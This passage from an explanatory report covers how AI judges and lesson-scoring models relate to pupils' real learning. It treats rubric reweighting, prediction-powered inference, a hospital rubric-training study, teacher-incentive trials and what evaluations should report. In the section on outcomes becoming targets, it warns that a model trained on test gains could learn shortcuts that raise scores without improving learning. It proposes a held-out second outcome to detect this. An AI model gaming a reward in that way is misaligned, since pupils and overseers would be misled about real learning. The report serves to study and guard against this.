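In simulations, Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that, at that level of agreement, there is too little random error to hide a small, consistent bias in the judge.

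The main weakness of a narrower claim is that people may ignore it. Once every teacher has a score, a head teacher deciding whom to promote can rank candidates by it, whatever the documentation says. Withholding individual scores is safer than releasing them with a label. Narrowing the claim also leaves the district with no way to tell which lessons work.

### Reweight the rubric

If some rubric items predict learning better than others, the district could give them more weight. Take two items, classroom management and explanations, with correlations r₁ and r₂ with learning and ρ with each other. When all the measures have the same spread, the weights that best predict learning are

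w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²) and w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²).

If r₁ is 0.20, r₂ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5, the weights are 0.23 for management and −0.07 for explanations. The weighted score correlates with learning at √(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂), or 0.21, compared with 0.14 if the two items count equally.

The negative weight on explanations means that a teacher would lose points for explaining better, which few teachers would accept. Explanations correlate positively with learning, but only because teachers who explain well also tend to manage the class well. The district could avoid the problem by dropping the explanation item and scoring management alone, which gives a correlation of 0.20, only slightly lower than under the new weights.

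All this assumes the district knows the correlations, but it has to estimate them from a limited number of teachers, so its weights will partly fit noise. The table shows how well the estimated weights would work on average for new teachers, if all the measures follow bell curves.

| Teachers used to estimate the weights | Average correlation with learning for new teachers |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.12 |
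| 50 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 |

With 25 teachers, reweighting does worse than counting the items equally (0.14), and with 50 it hardly helps. The problem gets worse with more items. If a district fitted weights for 25 items to data on 300 teachers, the weighted score would correlate with those teachers' results at about 0.29 even if none of the items were related to learning. That is well above the 0.18 for CLASS observers, so the district could easily mistake it for success. It should test the weights on teachers it did not use to estimate them, and if it has few outcomes, it should keep the weights closer to equal than the fitted values.

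The potential gain from treating items differently is also unclear. Hardy and Kim attribute 8% of the variation in squared error to the rubric item alone, but the interval for that estimate runs from 1% to 62%.

A developer without outcome data might instead remove a preference that looks like a bias, such as one for long answers or for praise, but doing so can make the scores less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on machine-written summaries, where longer summaries did tend to get better human scores. With the correction, the share of the best summaries that the judge identified fell from 0.52 to 0.43. A correction for praise would likewise make lesson scores less accurate if effective teachers praise more.

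Reweighting is better suited to a model that grades work than to one that produces it, because a developer who trains a lesson-writing model on the new weights still needs to run a trial of the lessons it writes.

### Combine the scores with measured outcomes

A district may not need a reliable score for every lesson. If it wants to know how much pupils learn on average from a set of AI-written plans, it can measure the outcome in a few classes and use the system's predictions for the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a method for this. It starts from the average prediction over a large group of cases and corrects it by the average error in a small measured sample:

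estimate = average prediction in the large group + average of (measured outcome − prediction) in the sample.

Suppose 5,000 classes use the plans, and the district tests pupils before and after the unit in another 200 classes chosen at random. The system predicts an average gain of 4.0 points for the 5,000 classes. For the 200 tested classes, it predicts an average gain of 3.8 points, but the actual average is 2.5, so it overpredicts by 1.3 points on average. The corrected estimate for the 5,000 classes is 4.0 − 1.3 = 2.7 points.

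The 95% interval around this estimate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / 200 + variance of the predictions / 5,000).

If the standard deviation is 5 for the gains, 4 for the predictions and 3 for the errors, the predictions correlate with the gains at 0.8 and the interval is ±0.43 points. The 200 tests alone would give ±0.69. Without the predictions, the district would have to test about 520 classes to get ±0.43.

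Now suppose the predictions vary just as much but have nothing to do with the gains. The errors then have a standard deviation of 6.4 and the interval widens to ±0.89, so the district would have done better to ignore the system. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by adding a weight, λ:

estimate = average measured outcome + λ × (average prediction in the large group − average prediction in the sample).

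With λ = 1 this is the original method, and in the example it again gives 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7. With λ = 0 it is the average of the measured classes. The analyst estimates λ from the data, and λ falls towards zero when the predictions are poor.

The share of measurements saved is about the square of the correlation when the best weight is used and the group of unmeasured cases is very large. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows this for comparisons of translation systems. The table applies the rule to a study that would otherwise need to measure 1,000 outcomes.

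| Correlation between score and outcome | Share saved | Outcomes still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.117 | 1% | 986 |
| 0.18 | 3% | 968 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 798 |
| 0.65 | 42% | 578 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 360 |

Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a system whose scores correlate with learning at −0.15 saves about 2%, as much as one at +0.15. Gao and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage, because the method makes a misleading score slightly useful.

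The rule ignores the error added by estimating λ from a small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with n measured outcomes and data that follow a bell curve, the method beats the measured outcomes alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). A score that correlates at 0.18 therefore needs at least 33 measured classes to help, and one at 0.117 needs at least 76. Arawjo is stricter, suggesting at least 15 measured cases and a squared correlation of at least 0.4 for the method to be worthwhile. Below 0.2, the judge is too poor to use. For lesson scores the squared correlation is around 0.03, so a district would do better to spend its money testing more classes.

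The method also has to start from the right measurements. The studies of translation and of language-model judges use human judgements as the standard, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise calls for a set of cases labelled by people. That makes sense when the goal is to match human judgement. But a district that used raters' scores as its measured sample would correct the system towards those scores and leave the gap between the scores and learning unchanged.

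The measured classes must also be a random sample of the classes the district wants to know about. If only confident teachers agree to the extra tests, the correction will be wrong for the others. The correction does have the advantage of coming from current classes, whereas a surrogate index relies on older records. Even with a perfect sample, the result is an average for a group. It does not make any single teacher's score more accurate, so it can't justify ranking teachers.

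### Put later events into the rubric

A developer could also try to build outcomes into the rubric. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this for hospital care. The researchers took admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and split each one at a random point. A language model with access to the whole record then wrote a question that a doctor could face at that point, such as whether to change an antibiotic dose because of the patient's kidney function. It also wrote a reference answer, supported by at least one later event in the record, and a rubric for that case. Each criterion carried between −10 and +10 points.

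The model being trained received only the record up to the split and the score a grader gave its answer, not the rubric or the later events. The later events could therefore affect the reward without revealing the answer to the model.

On admissions held back for testing, the original model, Qwen3-8B, scored 75.3%. Reinforcement learning on the rubrics raised this to 78.0%, about level with GPT-5 at 77.8%. The researchers then kept about 15% of the changes training had made to the model's parameters and added those to the original model, which raised the score to 84.9%. Most of the improvement came from this merging step. Their comparisons of training methods all used material written with access to the later record, so they don't show how much that information helped.

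The later events are also a weaker kind of outcome than the word suggests, because they are largely what the hospital did next, such as giving drugs, carrying out procedures and moving patients between wards. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, to keep only successful care. But for most patients who recover, many of the decisions made no difference, and some patients recover despite bad ones. Without the patients who did badly, the rubrics can't separate the decisions that helped from those that didn't. They mostly reward agreement with the treating doctors, who are experts too. Later test results are more informative, since they can show that an early diagnosis was wrong.

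Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's in 85.6% of blind comparisons, while two family doctors had no clear preference, choosing them in 48.0%. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long. The surgeons liked their completeness, but the family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer tests. A hospital has used the system for over six months to draft thousands of notes a day, which shows that clinicians find it usable but not that patients do better.

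For lessons, a stronger version would give the rubric writer transcripts from classes that learned a lot and classes that learned little, along with the pupils' later test answers. The developer could train one model on those rubrics and another on rubrics written without the test answers, then compare the two in a trial. Hardy's earlier work on small specialised models suggests using outcomes more modestly, by checking learning data during training and stopping when the relation with learning starts to weaken.

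### When the outcome becomes the target

The better an outcome measure is, the more tempting it is to reward people or models for raising it. Schools have long experience with such rewards. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a randomised trial in 100 Kenyan primary schools. In half of them, teachers could win prizes worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary if their school did well on the district exams. Pupils who missed an exam counted as having very low scores, so schools could not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

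Schools in the programme did much better on the formula that decided the prizes, but about two-thirds of that improvement came from more pupils sitting the exams. Scores on those exams also rose. On separate exams with no prizes attached, the estimated gains were small and not statistically significant. Teachers were absent as often as before, about a fifth of the time, and set no more homework, but their schools held more test-preparation sessions. Gains were larger on multiple-choice questions than on questions where pupils had to fill in the answer, which suggests pupils had learned how to take the test. The improvement on the prize formula did not last after the programme ended.

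Richer school systems show the same pattern. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) found that gains on a high-stakes test in Chicago came largely from test-specific skills and pupils' effort, with no comparable gain on a state exam without consequences. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies. In Texas, the pass rate on the tenth-grade exam rose from 57% to 78% between 1994 and 2000. An article in Education Next (2022) cautions that scores on high-stakes tests often rise dramatically under such policies, while scores on low-stakes tests of similar content rise slightly or not at all.

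Exam results can matter to pupils in their own right. In Kenya, for example, they help decide who gets a place in secondary school. But Glewwe and colleagues point out that unless pupils have also learned more, one pupil's place comes at another's expense.

A model trained on test gains could find the same shortcuts faster than teachers did, for example by writing lesson plans that drill the question types on the state test. The researchers in the Kenyan trial could tell that the gains were narrow because they had a second exam, in a different format, that didn't affect the prizes. A developer who trains on one outcome should likewise keep another out of training, and preferably measure it a year or more later. If the first improves and the second doesn't, the model has probably learned shortcuts that only work on the first.

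### What to report

Hardy and Kim argue that evaluations should name an intended impact, even when the data are noisy, and report the uncertainty along with the estimate. The table shows what this could look like for a system that scores lessons. The figures are invented and assume one lesson from each of 300 teachers.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Fourth-grade pupils' gain on the state mathematics test in May, relative to prediction |
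| Expert baseline | Trained raters' tau with the gain, same lessons: 0.08 (0.00 to 0.16) |
| Proxy alignment | System's tau with the raters: 0.40 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Impact alignment | System's tau with the gain: −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.03) |
| Results by item | Behaviour management: −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02); instructional dialogue: 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) |
| Effect of selection | The 30 highest-scoring teachers' average gain was 0.14 standard deviations below the mean (from 0.50 below to 0.22 above) |
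| Who bears the errors | Teachers with many pupils learning English scored 0.3 standard deviations lower than other teachers with the same gains |

The report should also state how many separate teachers the data cover and list every item the evaluator tested.

In the selection example, the district can't tell from the data whether the top scorers are better or worse than average, which is reason enough not to promote them based on their scores.

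An average can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. For example, MET observers gave lower scores to English lessons in classes with more pupils from ethnic minorities. A system that writes advice can have a similar problem because, as Hardy and Kim note, the people who most need guidance are often the least able to tell whether it is good. An experienced teacher may discard a poor lesson plan that a new teacher would follow, so the evaluator should report results for new teachers' classes separately.
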